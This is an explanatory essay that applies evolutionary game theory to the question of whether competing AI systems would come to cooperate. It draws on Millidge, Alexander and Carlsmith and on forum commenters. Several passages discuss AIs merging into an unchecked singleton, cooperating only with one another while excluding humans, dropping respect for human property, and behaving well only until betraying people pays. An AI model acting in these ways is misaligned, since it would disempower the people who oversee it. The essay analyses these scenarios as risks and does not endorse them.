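# Long-run cooperation and catastrophic transitions: does it matter where AI competition ends if the losses come on the way?

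## What are a long-run equilibrium and a transient?

A long-run equilibrium is the state in which a changing system finally settles, and a transient is what the system does before then. Ecologists use the two terms for animal populations, and economists and philosophers use them for customs and norms. Some writers, including the artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Beren Millidge, expect competition among many AI systems to favour cooperation in the end, as it often has in biology. That argument is about the equilibrium, but anyone who has to live through the change also has reason to ask about the transient.

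Suppose that three villages fish each of two lakes. On both lakes, the villagers end up keeping to quotas, with a healthy stock and the same yearly catch. One lake's villagers get there in a few seasons, while the other's overfish for twenty years, and in the sixth year the village with no farmland starves. The two surviving villages later agree on quotas and prosper. A visitor who measured the catch a century later would find no difference between the lakes.

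*Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, 2016) shows the same gap in a simple model of how carbon moves between land, sea and air. As long as people harvest plant matter below a critical rate, the model returns to a world with vegetation after every disturbance. The usual measure of stability, the share of disturbances from which a system returns, is therefore at its maximum. But after some disturbances, the model planet slowly passes very close to a global desert on its way back, which would be catastrophic for life. Van Kan and colleagues therefore count only the disturbances from which the system returns within a set time, which gives a lower figure than the usual measure when some returns take too long.

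### Two games

Cooperation here means behaviour that costs the actor something and benefits others, such as keeping to a fishing quota. Defection means taking the benefit of others' cooperation without paying its cost; biologists often call defectors cheaters. The standard model of the conflict between them is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, gives it these payoffs, where each number is what the player choosing the row receives:

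| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting gives a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out, a game is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs have this order, whatever the exact numbers: defecting alone is best, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and cooperating alone is worst. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome from which neither player gains by changing only their own choice.

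In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium too. In the story, which comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone.

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Hunting stag means giving up a certain hare. A hunter who is sure of the partner should still hunt stag, but one who expects the partner to desert should hunt hare. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare. Hare hunting is therefore safer, and game theorists call it the risk-dominant equilibrium, although both hunters would be better off hunting stag together.

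Repetition can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms supposes that after each round there is a 60 per cent chance of another, so an encounter lasts two and a half rounds on average. Some players always defect. Others play a strategy called Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Two Trigger players earn 5 each. A defector who meets a Trigger player gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 4.5, so defecting against Trigger now earns less than cooperating. But cooperating is still risky, because a Trigger player who meets a defector gets only 1.5, while two defectors get 2.5 each. If the chance of another round falls below one half, defecting against a Trigger player earns more again.

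### How a population changes

To get from two players to a population, evolutionary game theorists most often use the replicator dynamics. Imagine a very large population whose members meet at random and play one of these games. Let *x* be the share of the population that uses a given strategy. In the form that Miękisz, in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, derives, the share changes at the rate

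dx/dt = x (U − Ū)

where U is the average payoff to that strategy and Ū is the average payoff in the whole population. Strategies that do better than average grow, and strategies that do worse than average shrink. The factor *x* is there because growth needs a base: a strategy with few users has few offspring or few imitators.

The equation doesn't require genes. Suppose people occasionally compare their last payoff with that of someone picked at random, and switch to that person's strategy with a probability proportional to how much better it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) reports Karl Schlag's result that this learning rule yields the same dynamics. This is why researchers use the equation to study norms and institutions as well as biology.

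With only two strategies, the equation becomes *x*(1 − *x*) times the first strategy's payoff minus the second's, where *x* is the share of the population playing the first. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperators always earn one point less than defectors, so their share falls from any mixed starting point. In the stag hunt, with *x* as the share hunting stag, the payoff difference is 4*x* − 3, which is positive when *x* is above 75 per cent and negative when it is below. Everyone therefore ends up hunting stag if the share starts above 75 per cent, and hare if it starts below.

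### A ball on an uneven surface

In *Transient phenomena in ecology* (2018), Hastings, Abbott and colleagues picture an ecosystem as a ball rolling on an uneven surface. Each point on the surface is a possible state of the ecosystem, and the slope gives the direction of change.

An equilibrium is a state that a system stays in unless something disturbs it. For a ball on hilly ground, the bottom of a valley is an equilibrium, and so is the top of a ridge, though a slight push will send the ball rolling off the ridge. An attractor is a state that the system moves towards from nearby starting points, so valley bottoms are attractors and ridge tops are not. An attractor can also be a repeating pattern, such as a regular cycle in the numbers of predators and prey, which the rolling ball doesn't illustrate well. The basin of attraction is all the ground from which the ball rolls into a particular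 valley, and the separatrix is the ridge line between two basins.

The surface for the stag hunt is a line running from no stag hunters to all stag hunters. It has a valley at each end and a ridge at 75 per cent, so the basin of hare hunting is three times as wide as that of stag hunting. When Miękisz raises the value of a hunter's share of the stag from 4 to 5, the ridge moves to 60 per cent. The surface for the prisoner's dilemma has no ridge and slopes down all the way from universal cooperation to universal defection. A population of pure cooperators is in equilibrium at the top of that slope, but only until one defector appears.

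A population can become worse off as the ball rolls downhill. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff falls steadily from 2 to 1 on the way down. Physical systems tend towards a minimum of energy, but Miękisz points out that populations have no comparable general quantity that improves as they move.

A transient is a system's behavior before it reaches its long-run equilibrium, like the rolling of a ball before it settles. It can be short, or it can last so long that it looks like an equilibrium, as when the ball is on a nearly flat slope. Hastings and colleagues call a transient long when a system stays in one apparently stable pattern for a long time and then switches to another in far less time. The first pattern may last dozens or even hundreds of generations, so someone who watches for only fifty may think it is permanent. The pattern can end without any change outside the system.

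Convergence time is how long a system takes to get close to its long-run behaviour. Most smooth models slow down as they approach that behaviour and never quite reach it, so the measured time depends on how close counts as close enough. *Timing of Transients* (Kittel, Heitzig and colleagues, 2016) treats this as the basic difficulty in measuring transients. In the stag hunt, populations that start nearer the tipping point reach the same equilibrium but take far longer. If 99 per cent stag hunters counts as arrival, solving the equation gives 2.9 units of the model's time for a population that starts at 90 per cent, 7.3 for one that starts at 76 per cent, and 10.4 for one that starts at 75.1 per cent. Raising the cutoff to 99.9 per cent adds another 2.3 units to each.

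Duration is also different from damage. Kittel and colleagues propose a second measure, which adds up the system's distance from its attractor until it gets there, where "distance" can stand for whatever harm comes from being away. In one of their examples, two starting points have the same total, although one is further from the attractor and the system returns from it sooner. This sum suits harms that stop when the system recovers, but it fits the starved village badly because no number of good seasons afterwards can undo that loss.

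An absorbing state is one that a system cannot leave once it has entered, such as extinction, so a later equilibrium cannot undo the loss. In the replicator equation, a strategy that nobody uses can never come back, because there is nobody to copy, but a strategy that somebody uses never reaches zero in finite time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A group in the equation can therefore shrink to a millionth of its former size and recover, which a village of 300 people could not do. Hastings and colleagues note that when the numbers of predators and prey swing close to zero in a real population, chance events at the low point can wipe out one or both species. A smooth model that ends well may therefore include a period that no real group would survive.

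### Many AIs or one

The AI transition, which many writers call the takeoff, is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it and spreads through society. It could lead to two quite different worlds. In one, many AI systems have different owners or different aims, and none of them can override the rest. How well each system does depends on how the others treat it, and developers, customers or the systems themselves copy the conduct that succeeds. The games and equations above can at least be applied to such a world.

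The other world has a singleton, a single agent or coalition powerful enough that no rival can check it. This world has no population of competitors, and how everyone else fares depends on what the singleton wants. It might treat them well, but they can't deter it by threatening to retaliate, which is what made cheating unprofitable in the repeated game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related case from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Everybody is better off if all disarm than in a state of general hostility, but if all disarm except one, that one can subjugate the others and leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed.

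A transition could begin with many AIs and end with one. Predictions about the long-run equilibrium of competition among many AIs hold only if there are still many when it is reached. A singleton that nobody can check may also be very hard to remove, so its control would be close to an absorbing state.

### Stable, reachable, soon, inclusive

"Cooperation wins in the long run" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the rest.

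It can mean that cooperation is stable, so that once nearly everyone cooperates, small disturbances die away. In the stag hunt, for example, a population of stag hunters recovers if the share hunting stag falls to 80 per cent, but not if it falls to 70 per cent. Stability describes only what happens near one equilibrium. A population of hare hunters is just as stable, and Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, says that the replicator dynamics cannot carry such a population over to hunting stag.

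A stronger claim is that populations reach cooperation from most starting points. Whether they do depends on how wide the basin is and where real populations begin, since their starting mix isn't random. The hare-hunting basin covers three quarters of the line in the game above, yet in laboratory experiments that Skyrms describes, stag hunting was the most common choice in the first round. When members of a group then played repeatedly in random pairs, the group almost always ended at the equilibrium whose basin it began in, either all stag or all hare.

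Which equilibrium players reach can depend as much on how they learn as on where they start. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, show that in symmetric games with two strategies, a wide range of learning rules give the same basins. With three strategies, they construct games in which the basins under two common rules hardly overlap, so the two kinds of learner reach different equilibria from almost any starting point. A result about animals that reproduce or people who imitate may therefore not apply to AI systems that adapt in some other way.

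Whether cooperation comes soon is a further question, and "soon" only has meaning relative to some other length of time. On the second lake, that was how long a village without farmland could go without fish. The basin and the valley were the same for all three villages, and reaching a quota system took twenty years. That would have been quick enough for the two villages with farmland, but the third could last only six years.

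Cooperation can also last without including everyone. In one model that Skyrms discusses, stag hunters and hare hunters learn from experience whom to meet. They change their choice of prey only slowly, each time picking the best reply to the last partner they met. The population ends up in two classes that never deal with each other. Cooperation among the stag hunters is complete and lasting, but it excludes the hare hunters, who still have their hares. On the second lake, all the surviving villages cooperate, but the other villages are gone.

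## Why do some people expect cooperation to win among competing AIs?

People who expect competing AIs to end up cooperating mostly argue from evolution. Single cells joined into bodies and humans into societies, because a group whose members help each other can beat individuals who don't. If many AIs compete, the same pressure should favour those that work together. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (San Diego, December 2025) makes this case at length. Millidge was answering the much darker view of competition in Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014).

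### Alexander's Moloch

Alexander took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Moloch is a god who demands sacrifices, and Alexander used the name for a process that harms everyone in it and that nobody can stop alone. Rivals compete for one thing, such as profit, and one of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else, such as clean water. Those who make this sacrifice prosper, and the rest go under. Once all the survivors have made it, their relative positions are about the same as before, but all of them are worse off. The process repeats when someone finds another thing to give up.

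AIs could be especially prone to this because they can copy themselves quickly. As Millidge retells the argument, their numbers would grow until resources ran short, and AIs that spent resources on anything but growth would lose ground to those that didn't. The values their makers gave them would disappear, leaving near-identical systems that pursue only power and reproduction. Alexander's remedy was a "Gardener", a singleton that would pursue human values.

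Alexander later gave competition more credit. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), he argued that evolution works best with a mix of competition and slack, his term for freedom from competition. Without competition, a few animals might drift into having eyes, but eyes would never spread. Millidge values slack even less. Most changes to a working design make it worse, so he thinks creatures under no pressure tend to drift into strange forms that nobody would value. If he is right, human values came from competition, and more competition would not necessarily destroy them.

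### From competition to kindness

In the talk, Millidge starts with the fear that one type will crowd out all the others. Plankton compete fiercely in fairly uniform water, yet they remain very diverse. He offers several reasons. An organism has a limited supply of energy, so it can't be the best at everything. Each new species creates openings for others. And when one species becomes very common, selection favours rivals that counter it well, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Millidge compares this to politics, where the weaker parties band together against anyone who is about to take over.

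The diversity of species in the sea is a fair answer to the fear of uniformity, but it doesn't show that competition leads to cooperation, since many of those species eat each other. The argument for cooperation is that when individuals are fighting each other and some of them form an alliance, the alliance is much stronger than any individual outside it. Competition therefore rewards cooperation, even among agents who care only about themselves.

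Each member of an alliance gains by leaving the work to the others, so groups that last need ways to detect and punish defection. Millidge thinks many human values began as such devices. Anger drives people to punish rule-breakers. Envy, he suggests, helps stop any one member from becoming powerful enough to ignore the rest. Affection and friendship tie people to others who will help them when they are in trouble.

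Human societies then turned these drives into ideas such as duty, honour and justice. These ideas aren't innate, so each generation has to teach them to the next, and they become more abstract and easier to pass on. Political systems can work in the same way. In Millidge's account, liberalism lets people cooperate despite many disagreements, and liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He concludes that a society of AIs might invent similar ideas and systems for similar reasons. Today's language models also have a head start, because they learn from human text that contains these ideas.

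The argument is weakest on how much human values owe to general features of competition and how much to accidents of human history. Millidge notes that pets and other mammals also show affection, play and anger. But mammals share ancestors, so affection in dogs and in people did not evolve independently. Cooperation has evolved separately many times, as he says, but some of the most successful cases look nothing like friendship. Ants, for example, cooperate closely within a colony and fight neighboring colonies.

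### Six conditions

Millidge doesn't expect cooperative values to evolve everywhere. He lists six conditions for them, and considers how AIs might meet or break each one.

| Condition | Why AIs might meet it | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Many AIs together could restrain any one of them | Gaps in ability could become very large |
| Dealings from which both sides gain | AIs could trade, or merge and pursue a blend of their goals | Two AIs that each want only one thing may have little to trade |
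| A need to prevent defection and deception | Cheating may remain possible, as it is among humans | AIs may be able to read each other's internal states, which would make cheating very hard |
| Memory and reputation | AIs could track each other's conduct for far longer than humans can | He gives no reason |
| Good communication | AIs could pass internal states to each other directly | He gives no reason |
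| Limited computation | General rules may still be cheaper than working out each case | An AI might be able to calculate every time whether to defect |

He distinguishes between being stronger than any single rival and being stronger than all rivals combined. The strongest country still has to worry about an alliance of the others. Cooperation can survive large inequalities as long as no single AI, or closed group of AIs, could defeat all the rest together.

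AIs may also expect to deal with each other for a very long time, which gives them more to lose by cheating. In Skyrms's repeated game, the Trigger strategy cooperates until the other player cheats. When the chance of another round is 60 per cent, Trigger spreads only if more than two thirds of the population already use it. At 90 per cent, that threshold falls to one ninth. But long horizons don't help when the AIs' goals conflict. Millidge contrasts humans, who want many things at different times and so can usually find something to trade, with an AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staplers.

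Human-like values depend on agents needing to prevent cheating and having limited computation, but AIs could cooperate without either condition. AIs that could read each other's minds would have no need for honesty as a virtue, because none of them could lie. "Thou shalt not steal" is a rule of thumb for agents who can't work out every consequence of a theft. An AI that could work them out might still never steal, but only because it calculated each time that stealing was the worse choice. So the abilities that would make AIs better than humans at cooperating could also remove the reasons to develop anything like human morality.

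### When cooperation produces a singleton

Competition could lead AIs to cooperate so closely that they stop competing. Millidge argues that ancient Egypt never grew into a world empire because rulers have to rely on other people. A general sent to conquer new land might try to become pharaoh himself, and officials might keep the taxes they collect. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Without these coordination problems, AIs could merge into what he calls super-minds, as single cells once merged into animals. Other AIs might then find it more attractive to join the largest super-mind than to stay outside it, until only one was left.

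He accepts that competition may end in a singleton: "Once we have the singleton, we're not getting out of the singleton." He expects the probability of having reached one to rise over time. He also considers looser arrangements, like slime moulds, whose cells come together to reproduce and then separate again. Distance sets some limits, since a mind spread around the Sun would need minutes for each thought. But he estimates that a mind the size of the Earth could think at roughly human speed, so distance alone would not prevent a singleton on this planet.

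If Millidge is right about the drift, a cooperative world of many AIs is temporary, though perhaps very long-lived, and eventually settles into a singleton. He is fairly hopeful about that singleton's values, because a super-mind that grows by attracting members has to offer values that many minds can accept. A commenter on the talk replied that minds can merge without such widely acceptable values. If a super-mind wants paperclips and a newcomer with 1 per cent of the bargaining power wants staples, both gain by agreeing on a mind that cares 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples. What humans would get from such a merger would therefore depend on how much power they still had when they joined.

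### Can good values keep up?

In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that Alexander's essay treats two problems as one. One is waste, where competition leaves everyone worse off than an agreement would have. For example, two countries that would both prefer small arsenals build large ones because each fears the other. Since both would rather avoid this, Carlsmith is hopeful that better technology for making and keeping agreements will often let them. Millidge's argument also works best for this kind of competition, because those who find a way to cooperate do better than those who don't.

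The other problem is that good values may be a handicap, even when everyone is good at making agreements. Many writers on AI have assumed that they aren't, because agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. For example, someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness and an AI that wants to fill it with paperclips can both gather resources in the same way, and they don't need to act differently until later.

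Carlsmith's main counterexample is what he calls a locust, an agent that wants only to grow and consume. Suppose burning up an entire galaxy would let an agent reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster. Neither the friend of happiness nor the paperclip maker would do it, because both want to use the galaxy for something. They could also agree to hold back. A locust would burn it and move on, and nobody could offer it a deal to stop, because it wants to burn things.

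Carlsmith also lists more ordinary handicaps. Good agents may refuse to lie or to cause suffering. They may have fragile humans to protect, and may spend effort ensuring their successors share their values. They may also stop to think while others press ahead, which is a bigger disadvantage when everything is moving quickly. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require limits on some kinds of competition, although he warns that any power able to enforce them could bring tyranny or stagnation. One reader of his talk was less worried about locusts, because he or she thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that resources in space are easier to defend than to seize. In that case, locusts could not simply take what others already held.

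Like Millidge, Carlsmith is mainly asking where competition leads in the very long run. The two disagree less than it might seem, because Carlsmith allows that even a world of locusts would need intelligence and new technology, and that it might contain conscious minds. He doubts that it would contain much love, since agents who are nice only when it benefits them have little reason to be nice to the weak.

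### Cooperation among whom?

Several readers on the forum LessWrong, where the transcript also appeared, made a similar point about the weak. One reader could imagine machines with trust, reputations and coalitions, but saw no good reason to think that these would include humans, or even machines capable of feeling anything. The same reader wrote that corporations also have reputations and make agreements, but a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another pointed out that competition had produced goodness among humans of similar power, but that humans' treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Rough equality is Millidge's own first condition, and humans would not meet it if AIs became far more capable.

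A reply that appears to be Millidge's accepts most of this. He wrote that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but doesn't always. He added that cooperation may be "a fairly large attractor", meaning that many starting points lead to it, but that "this cooperation doesn't have to involve humans".

Humans might not need to compete for themselves. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a guard to protect their children. The guard can keep the children safe even if the children are weak and the parents are bad at guarding. Similarly, AIs could earn money and defend property on behalf of people who could do neither. This lasts only if the AIs stay loyal and other AIs respect those people's property.

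In an April 2023 blog post, Millidge himself doubted that they would. He expected AI to turn capital directly into intellectual work, so that the economy would no longer need people. Owners of even a little capital might live well for a time as the machine economy grew, but they would depend on much smarter beings respecting human property rights. He called it "unlikely in the extreme" that those beings would do so forever while competing hard with each other. He also expected copying, variation and selection to remove whatever concern for humans the AIs had started with. If AI advanced slowly and many kinds of AI multiplied, he thought humans were almost certainly doomed in the long run, though their odds were better in the short run.

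In that forecast, the danger comes at the end of the process, whereas in a rough transition to a cooperative equilibrium it would come at the start. By December 2025, Millidge was saying that competition among AIs was likely to produce cooperation, and he told his audience that his views had changed a lot. The two positions are compatible if the AIs end up cooperating only with each other.

### Useful partners and friends

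Another LessWrong commenter objected that cooperating because it is useful is different from friendship, in which people care about their friends for the friends' own sake. An agent that cooperates as a means to something else will stop when cooperating no longer helps, whether it calculates afresh each time or follows a habit. The commenter gave the example of a child who learns to ask their parents for lifts, then drops the habit almost at once when they grow up and no longer need lifts. A habit of cooperating might delay a betrayal a little, but only until the agent noticed that betrayal had become worthwhile.

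In what appears to be his reply, Millidge also grants this, since he doesn't expect the cooperation to have to match the values humans consider good. For anyone who cares about friendship itself, that makes the long-run outcome less attractive. It also matters for safety during the early years of the transition, when AIs may need people to run power stations, build chips and keep courts working. If AIs cooperate only because of that need, their good behaviour in those years is weak evidence about what will happen once they can do these things themselves.

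### Before the cooperation starts

Millidge ended his talk with ways to bring humans into a society of AIs, which surprised one commenter. The commenter argued that people often cooperate even when they could gain by cheating, which makes them easy to exploit. This habit works while humans are the only players, they argued, but not after "flexible, selfish, fast replicators" arrive. They expected humans to be dead in such worlds, and all the interesting cooperation to happen after the weaker players had lost.

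Much of Millidge's argument supports this. Selection produces cooperative creatures by removing others, so there are losers even when the outcome is good. A group that adapts slowly can be among them, however willing it is to cooperate. In his account of how human values arose, Millidge doesn't estimate how long the same process would take among AIs or what would happen to humans in the meantime.

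His suggestions, which he called preliminary, would all have to work early. He wanted developers to make as many AIs as possible aligned, meaning that they want what people want them to want. If somebody then built an AI that wanted only paperclips, the others would have good reason to band together against it. The AIs wouldn't all need the same values, as long as their values overlapped enough and the overlap was good for humans. He also proposed connecting brains to computers so that people could communicate with AIs at closer to the AIs' own speed. As in the stag hunt, the outcome could then depend on which side of the separatrix the population was on when the competition began.

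The 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* explicitly contrasts the destination with the transition. Its author, who writes with help from an AI and has no academic position, expects superintelligent descendants of today's language models to be benevolent. The essay compares defection to cancer, in which a cell stops serving the body and grows for itself. Because healthy cells cooperate, the author regards defection as the exception in complex systems. The author also says that models trained on human writing will absorb human values deeply.

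The comparison with cancer is weaker than it looks. Cells in a body nearly all carry the same genes, so most of them can gain only if the body does. Competing AIs with different owners don't share an interest in this way. The author also argues that a mind that could foresee every consequence would choose to cooperate, because defection eventually destroys what it depends on. Millidge is less sure, since he can imagine such a mind forever calculating the best time to defect. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, better foresight wouldn't help, because defecting is still the better choice for each player.

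The author's warning about the transition doesn't depend on these arguments. In the years before superintelligence, people could use narrower AI systems for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and could destroy each other or concentrate power so much that a good outcome became impossible. This danger comes from human rivals rather than the fast-copying AIs the LessWrong commenter feared, but it also threatens Millidge's equilibrium. If one government or company used AI to become so powerful that no rival could challenge it, that would end the rough equality of power he thinks cooperation needs, before competition among AIs had time to produce cooperation.

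## Does evolutionary game theory predict that cooperation wins?

Evolutionary game theory shows how cooperation can survive among selfish competitors, but it doesn't predict that cooperation will win. In most standard models defection can survive too, and over very long periods some populations keep alternating between the two. The outcome depends on how many players there are, how often they meet, how they find new strategies, and whether the payoffs stay the same.

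### The chance of meeting again

As in Skyrms's repeated game, cooperation can benefit a player when defecting now would lose the partner's cooperation in later rounds. To find how much repetition this takes in general, let δ be the chance that another round follows, so an encounter lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector.

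Suppose the partner plays Trigger, which game theorists also call grim. A player who always cooperates with this partner expects a total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, for an expected total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With Skyrms's payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 for T, R and P, this gives the threshold of one half.

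Tit-for-tat is more forgiving. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did last. A player can therefore cheat in a second way, by defecting once and then going back to cooperating while accepting one round of retaliation. The player gains T − R now and loses R − S one round later, and so gains nothing overall if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). Both conditions must hold for tit-for-tat, and with Skyrms's payoffs both thresholds are one half.

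Both conditions reduce to δ ≥ *c*/*b* if cooperating lowers the actor's payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by *b*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, cooperation can hold when the chance of meeting again is at least one in three.

The players also must not know which round will be the last. As García and van Veelen (2018) explain in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, nobody can retaliate after a known final round, so rational players defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even with an uncertain end, evolving populations may need more repetition than the formula requires. In the simulations in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, cooperation was unlikely to evolve when games lasted fewer than about ten rounds.

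### Nowak's five routes

Repetition is one of several ways to protect cooperators. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak described five, each with a condition on the ratio of benefit to cost. The last column below shows what each condition requires when the benefit is three times the cost.

| Route | How it protects cooperators | Condition | If *b* = 3*c* |
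|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatives share genes, so a gene for helping also helps copies of itself | *b*/*c* > 1/*r*, where *r* is relatedness | Relatedness above 1/3; full siblings have 1/2 |
| Direct reciprocity | Partners meet again and can retaliate | *b*/*c* > 1/δ | A chance of another round above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | Players help those with a good reputation | *b*/*c* > 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation | A chance above 1/3 |
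| Network reciprocity | Players deal only with neighbours, so cooperators can form clusters | *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the average number of neighbours | Fewer than three neighbours |
| Group selection | Groups of cooperators grow and split faster | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, for *m* groups of at most *n* members | More than ten groups, if each has up to 20 members |

Each route works by making cooperators more likely than defectors to receive help. Millidge's condition of memory and reputation covers direct and indirect reciprocity. Kin selection might work unusually well among copies of one AI model, but humans would not be their kin.

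Some of these conditions are much harder to meet than others. The chance that two strangers will meet again may well be above one third, but few people or machines have fewer than three neighbours. Nowak's rules for networks and groups also assume weak selection, meaning that the game only slightly affects how fast a strategy spreads.

### Too many equilibria

Meeting one of these conditions doesn't rule out defection. If everyone else always defects, a lone cooperator only loses points, however likely the players are to meet again. So universal defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

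There are many other equilibria in between. By the folk theorem, if δ is large enough, the players can sustain in equilibrium any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than mutual defection would. Suppose two players agree to cooperate only in every second round, and to defect for good if either breaks the agreement. With Skyrms's payoffs, neither gains by breaking it once the chance of another round exceeds about 71 per cent. They could have cooperated in every round, but their individual incentives don't push them to do so.

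An equilibrium can also be unfair. Suppose both players cooperate for two rounds, then the same player defects in every third round while the other cooperates. The defector averages 2.33 points a round and the other player 1.33. The other player would do better in an equal arrangement, but still prefers this one to mutual defection, which gives 1 point a round. If the players are patient enough, the threat of permanent defection sustains this unfair arrangement as it would a fair one. So even if we correctly predicted lasting cooperation, we still wouldn't know who would get most of the benefit.

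### When mistakes favour the safer choice

One way to choose among several equilibria is to suppose that players sometimes make mistakes and ask where the population spends its time. In 1990, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed a criterion for this called stochastic stability. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there in the long run does not shrink to zero as mistakes become vanishingly rare. If only one state is stochastically stable, the population spends almost all its time there when mistakes are rare.

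In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob applied the test to populations of fixed size. Miękisz restates their model in *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players*. Each player plays against everyone else, the strategy with the higher average payoff spreads, and each player has a small chance of switching strategy by mistake. In games like the stag hunt, the population ends up spending almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

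Suppose 20 hunters play the earlier stag hunt, where a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3. A stag hunter does better than a hare hunter only if at least 15 of the other 19 hunt stag. If everyone hunts stag and five hunters switch by mistake in the same period, the remaining 15 stag hunters each have only 14 partners. Their average payoff falls to 2.95, below the 3 from hunting hare, so the whole population moves to hare. To return to stag, 16 hare hunters must switch by mistake in the same period.

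If a mistake has probability ε, the chance of leaving stag hunting is roughly proportional to ε⁵ and the chance of leaving hare hunting to ε¹⁶. As mistakes become rarer, the chance of leaving hare hunting shrinks far faster. Even with a 10 per cent chance of a mistake, if everyone adopts the better-paying hunt after each period, the population spends less than one period in a hundred billion in the stag-hunting state, although every hunter would get 4 in that state and gets only 3 from hunting hare.

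The calculation ranks the two states by how much time the population spends in each, but leaves out the time it takes to move between them, which can be enormous. It also favours the safer strategy, which isn't always the worse one. If a hunter's share of the stag were worth more than 6, hunting stag would be risk-dominant as well as better for everyone, and mistakes would lead the population to spend more of its time hunting stag.

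Small changes to the model can reverse the result. In a 1996 version by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo, each player meets only one randomly chosen partner per period. If two of the 20 hare hunters switch to stag by mistake and happen to meet, they average 4 points while everyone else gets 3. If all the players then copy the higher-scoring strategy at once, everyone hunts stag. Moving everyone from stag back to hare still takes at least five mistakes, so stag hunting is stochastically stable in this version.

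Miękisz showed that this good outcome is fragile. If the rate of mistakes is fixed and players change strategy one at a time, a large enough population again spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium. This happens because chance pairings average out in a large population, so a lucky one no longer changes what everybody does. In a very small population, a single mistake can end cooperation. If one of four stag hunters switches to hare by mistake, the average payoff for stag falls to 2.67, which is low enough to make the others switch too.

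The same reasoning applies to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because choosing between Trigger and always defecting is a kind of stag hunt. With Skyrms's payoffs, Trigger spreads when its share of the population exceeds (1 − δ)/δ. How low this threshold has to be for cooperation to win depends on what "winning" means.

| What Trigger has to do | Threshold share | Chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
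| Survive once everyone uses it | Below 100% | Above 50% |
| Be risk-dominant | Below 50% | Above 67% |
| Have better than neutral odds of taking over, starting from one player | Below 33% | Above 75% |

The last row uses the one-third rule from *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. A newcomer whose strategy is neither better nor worse than the others has a 1 in *N* chance of eventually taking over a population of *N*. Under the rule, a new strategy in a large population with weak selection has a higher chance than that if its threshold is below one third. Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof (2006) found in *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* that the rule holds only when selection is so weak, relative to population size, that chance largely decides the outcome. If selection is strong relative to population size, a lone Trigger player among defectors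 has less than a 1 in *N* chance of taking over, even when the threshold is well below one third.

### Cycles

In these models, a population with only two strategies spends most of its time with nearly everyone playing the same one, but a population with three may keep shifting among them. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied a finite population with three strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: always defect, always cooperate, and tit-for-tat. Successful strategies spread, and mutation occasionally introduces one of the others. Always defecting is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that does better against itself than any rival does against it, so it would be the natural prediction for an infinitely large population. But the finite population cycled from defection to tit-for-tat, to unconditional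 cooperation, and back to defection.

Tit-for-tat can replace defection because defectors can hardly exploit it and two tit-for-tat players do well together. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives a single tit-for-tat player in a population of 100 defectors a 1.3 per cent chance of taking over, against 1 per cent for a neutral newcomer. Once everyone plays tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators have an advantage if players sometimes defect by accident, because one accident can set off a long run of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players, while unconditional cooperators keep cooperating. But defectors soon take over a population that never retaliates.

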